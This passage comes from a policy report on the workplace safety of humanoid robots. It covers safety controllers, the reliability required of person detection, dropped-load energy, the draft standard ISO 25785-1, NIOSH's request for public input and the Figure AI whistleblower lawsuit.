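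An assessment covers only the software that was running at the time. DGUV recommends repeating force measurements after a program change, which would mean 52 rounds of tests a year for a robot with weekly updates. Few employers would test that often, but they can't assume that an update is minor. In the Unitree Go2 experiment described earlier, a new gait let the same model of robot walk nine times as long with the same load. A change that large could also affect how a robot stops or falls.

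The checksums OSHA recommends would show that someone had changed the safety settings, but not whether the change made the robot more dangerous. Learned software can also behave unexpectedly without an update if the robot encounters a situation unlike those in its training.

For these reasons, engineers usually keep a separate safety controller, a small computer with simple, fixed rules. It might cap the robot's speed or stop it when a sensor detects someone, whatever the main software commands. Engineers can test a few hundred lines of fixed rules far more thoroughly than a learned model with millions of parameters. They can also update the main software without changing the safety rules. Digit's onboard safety controller is meant to step in when the main system has a bug or makes a bad decision.

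This separation works well for an arm, because the safety controller can always cut the power. On a humanoid, the controller has to request a controlled stop, and something has to keep the robot balanced while it kneels. If the learned software does the balancing, the safety controller depends on the system it is supposed to override, and a routine update could change the emergency stop.

A maker could avoid this by keeping a fixed kneeling routine in the safety system and testing it separately. The routine would have to work from any posture the main software might leave the robot in, including mid-stride with a heavy tote. That would be hard to prove, but it is a much narrower problem than proving that all of the robot's behavior is safe. Makers could also try each update on a few robots behind barriers before sending it to the rest. This matters more as fleets grow, because one faulty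 update could affect every robot at once.

### How reliable person detection would have to be

Engineers rate safety functions by performance level, from a (least reliable) to e (most reliable). At level d, a function must average fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Standards for driverless trucks and mobile robots generally require level d for the function that detects people and stops the machine. A humanoid working without a fence should need at least level d, because it could fall on someone it failed to detect. Agility's 2025 version of Digit had a safety controller that provided functions at level d, according to Automation World, but that rating doesn't automatically cover the cameras and AI that detect people.

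Fleets accumulate operating hours quickly. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) presents the company's aim in terms of a fleet. If 500 robots each worked 20 hours a day, they would run for 3.65 million hours a year. Level d allows up to one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the fleet could have up to three or four dangerous failures of this function a year. Most would probably harm nobody, because a person would also have to be in the way.

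Operating experience can't yet show that a humanoid reaches this level. Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026. Even if their safety systems had never failed in that time, statisticians could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below:

3/65,000 ≈ 46 failures per million hours

Showing a failure rate below one per million hours would take about 3 million operating hours without a failure, or 411 years for one robot working 20 hours a day. The existing operating hours also come mostly from older robots behind barriers. Makers therefore have to rely on analyzing the design, testing components and deliberately introducing faults.

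An AI detector can also miss someone even when all its parts are working. Suppose a robot meets 20 people an hour and its detector misses one in 1,000. It would miss someone every 50 hours on average, a rate 20,000 times the maximum failure rate for level d. The robot might detect the person a moment later, because its camera takes many pictures a second, but more pictures don't help much if the person is crouching behind a pallet or wearing clothing unlike any in the detector's training data.

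Adding a different kind of sensor, such as a safety-rated laser scanner, makes it less likely that all the sensors fail at once. Digit 5 runs its human detection on an NVIDIA computer, part of a system NVIDIA adapted from its work on driverless cars. Agility is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification on AI in safety functions. The company wants makers to measure how often AI models fail and why, and to keep monitoring them after deployment. That would be more useful than a single accuracy figure, but buyers would still need to know how small the remaining risk must be.

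### Loads near or above people

OSHA and ISO appear to set no limit on how much weight a robot may carry near people. OSHA does require crane operators to avoid moving loads over people, and it prohibits employers from letting anyone stand or walk under the raised part of a forklift. The forklift rule might cover a robot that counts as an industrial truck, but OSHA did not write it for a humanoid holding a tote above its head.

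A weight limit alone would not cover much of the danger, because the energy of a dropped load also depends on its height. Digit 5 can work at 2.2 m, and a 22.7 kg (50-pound) tote dropped from there would reach the floor with about 490 joules. American safety-toe shoes usually have to withstand about 102 joules. A 10 kg box at 2.2 m has almost as much energy as the 22.7 kg tote at waist height.

| Load | Height | Energy at floor level |
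|---|---|---|
| 22.7 kg | 2.2 m | 490 J |
| 22.7 kg | 1 m | 223 J |
| 10 kg | 2.2 m | 216 J |
| 22.7 kg | 0.4 m | 89 J |

A useful rule might therefore keep people out of the area where a raised load could land and require the gripper to keep hold of the load if the power fails. It could also require the robot to lower its load when someone approaches. But lowering a load and kneeling takes longer than kneeling alone, so people would have to stay farther away.

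Wise named payload control as one of seven challenges that makers must solve before humanoids can leave their work cells. The others were safety faults, human-robot interaction, safety zones, safety responses, safe manipulators and human detection.

### ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for balancing robots

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The robots may have any number of legs, wheels or arms, so the standard will cover four-legged robots and balancing wheeled robots as well as humanoids. It will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it won't cover robots in homes or retail stores.

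The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid that a person steers remotely all the time would fall outside it, although such a robot is just as heavy and just as likely to fall when its power fails. The draft does not cover hazards from:

- extreme climates and freezers
- explosive or corrosive environments
- underground or nuclear sites
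- special hygiene requirements
- dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids

Some of these exclusions affect ordinary workplaces. A frozen-food warehouse, for example, would need extra safety work even if its robot met the standard.

British experts could comment on the committee's initial proposal until April 2025. *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a listing by Serbia's standards institute (ISS), records a working-draft stage dated June 21, 2025. By June 2026, ISO had begun consulting its committee on a further draft (stage 30.20). A wider vote and final approval still have to follow. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a company in the working group, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. Automation World reported that completion could take up to four years.

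Agility plans general sales of Digit 5 for the end of 2027, so customers may be using it without barriers before ISO publishes the standard. Part 1 is also limited to the robot itself. ISO will develop a separate Part 2 on installing robots in workplaces, where most questions about aisles, corners and other people's movements belong. A3 is preparing a technical report on balancing robots, TR R15.108, for the American market.

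The standard could matter more in Europe. *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a listing by Germany's standards body, DIN, gives January 9, 2026 as the start date of a project to adopt it as a European standard. If the European Commission later lists that version in the *Official Journal*, manufacturers could use it to show that they comply with the Machinery Regulation.

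Robot makers are heavily involved in the work. Kevin Reese of Agility is the project leader, and the leadership group of the US delegation also includes people from Boston Dynamics and A3. According to Novanta, the working group wants to define safe outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them. This would allow for different designs, but the outcomes need to be measurable. A laboratory could test for a maximum fall distance or a required detection rate, but a rule such as "the robot shall stop safely" would give it little to test.

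Some articles, including Automation World's, give the number as ISO 25875. Searching for that number could easily turn up ISO's draft 25874, a different document, which covers safety requirements common to service and industrial robots.

### NIOSH's request for information

On November 23, 2026, NIOSH asked the public which research on humanoids at work should come first. Its notice contains eight questions and proposes no rules or policies, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026). The questions include:

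- which tasks humanoids could do
- how their benefits and risks compare with those of other robots
- how they might affect workers' trust and workload
- which hazards deserve the most attention
- which tests would show how safe they are in realistic conditions
- which safety controls and design features should have priority

NIOSH noted that humanoid robots may walk, handle objects, work autonomously or under remote control, and run software that changes. It said these traits may raise questions that experience with older robots can't fully answer. The public can comment until February 22, 2027, under docket number CDC-2026-1882 NIOSH-366.

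The question about realistic tests is probably the most useful, because employers and courts cannot easily judge whether a robot falls too often without an agreed way to count and compare falls. Agility and its customers could help by submitting records of falls, emergency stops and missed detections, including those that hurt nobody.

Any result will take time. NIOSH set up its Center for Occupational Robotics Research in 2017 and made a similar request about robots in general the following year, in its *Request for Information about Occupational Robotics Research Prioritization* (2018). More than eight years later, no federal robot regulation exists. But NIOSH's recommendations can spread widely without legal force, as its work on lifting shows.

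### The Figure AI lawsuit

Most evidence about how dangerous a humanoid is comes from its maker, and a lawsuit against Figure AI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to assess that evidence. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in federal court in northern California on November 21, 2025. He says that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly (Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025)).

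Ngo (2025) reports in *Engineer says he was fired* that Gruendel warned the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. According to Kalil in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the complaint bases the warning on tests of the Figure 02 robot. Fracturing a skull usually takes a few thousand newtons, whereas ISO's contact limit for the forehead is 130 N.

According to Notebookcheck, Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and will "thoroughly discredit" the allegations in court. Gruendel wants damages and a jury trial. There appears to be no report of a ruling or settlement, so the allegations remain unproven.

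Even if the test results are accurate, they don't by themselves show that Figure broke a safety rule. Many ordinary factory robots could fracture a skull, which is why employers fence them off. The results would matter far more for a robot designed to work near people or in homes. OSHA's rules protect employees, so they would not cover a family that buys a humanoid. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees household products, would be the more relevant federal agency.

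The suit also raises the question of disclosure. No federal rule requires a humanoid's maker to publish its impact tests before selling the robot, so buyers often have to rely on what the maker chooses to share. A buyer can still demand in its contract the test results and the software version tested.

### Whether humanoids need specific rules

One view is that the general duty clause and voluntary standards are enough for now. Humanoids are changing quickly, and a detailed rule could soon become obsolete or push makers toward a bad design. Japan's 80-watt threshold, for instance, encouraged small motors for years, although motor power is a poor measure of danger. OSHA also issues rules slowly. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a significant standard, and today's humanoids would probably be out of use by then.

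Robot makers generally favor flexible rules. Bivans argues that regulators are holding new robots to ideas designed for caged machines. In testimony to the Senate, Shelton welcomed the committee's interest in a "regulatory sandbox", which lets companies try new products under relaxed rules, usually for a limited time and with some supervision. A sandbox could produce the missing safety data if companies had to report every fall and near miss. Without that requirement, workers would take on extra risk and regulators would learn little.

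The general duty clause may also work better against falls than it first appears. Agility, Bivans and ISO have all described the hazard publicly, so an employer could hardly deny that the industry recognizes it. Agility's barriers are a practical fix.

The clause is much less helpful to an employer deciding in advance what is safe enough. It doesn't specify how far people should stay from a walking robot, how often a detector may miss someone, or which software updates require a new assessment. OSHA would have to argue each of these points separately, often after an injury. It would also be arguing against the employer rather than the maker, who knows how the robot balances and how its software has changed.

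The case for specific rules is therefore strongest for measurable requirements. A rule could require a maker to show that a robot carrying its rated load reaches a stable posture after defined faults, and that its person detection meets a stated performance level. It could also require the maker to repeat those tests when an update affects balance, stopping or detection. The maker could still choose how many sensors the robot has and how it kneels.

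In South Korea, a robot that meets recognized safety standards can be exempted from the legal requirement for fencing. American law could similarly require barriers around balancing robots until an independent laboratory has tested them against ISO 25785-1. This would protect workers in the years before the standard is ready and give manufacturers a strong reason to meet it afterward.

It would also slow the spread of humanoids, since many customers want to buy them to avoid barriers. And OSHA would have to keep the rule current, because a federal regulation normally refers to a particular edition of a standard. A rule based on the first edition of ISO 25785-1 could become as dated as OSHA's truck rule, which relies on a 1969 design standard.
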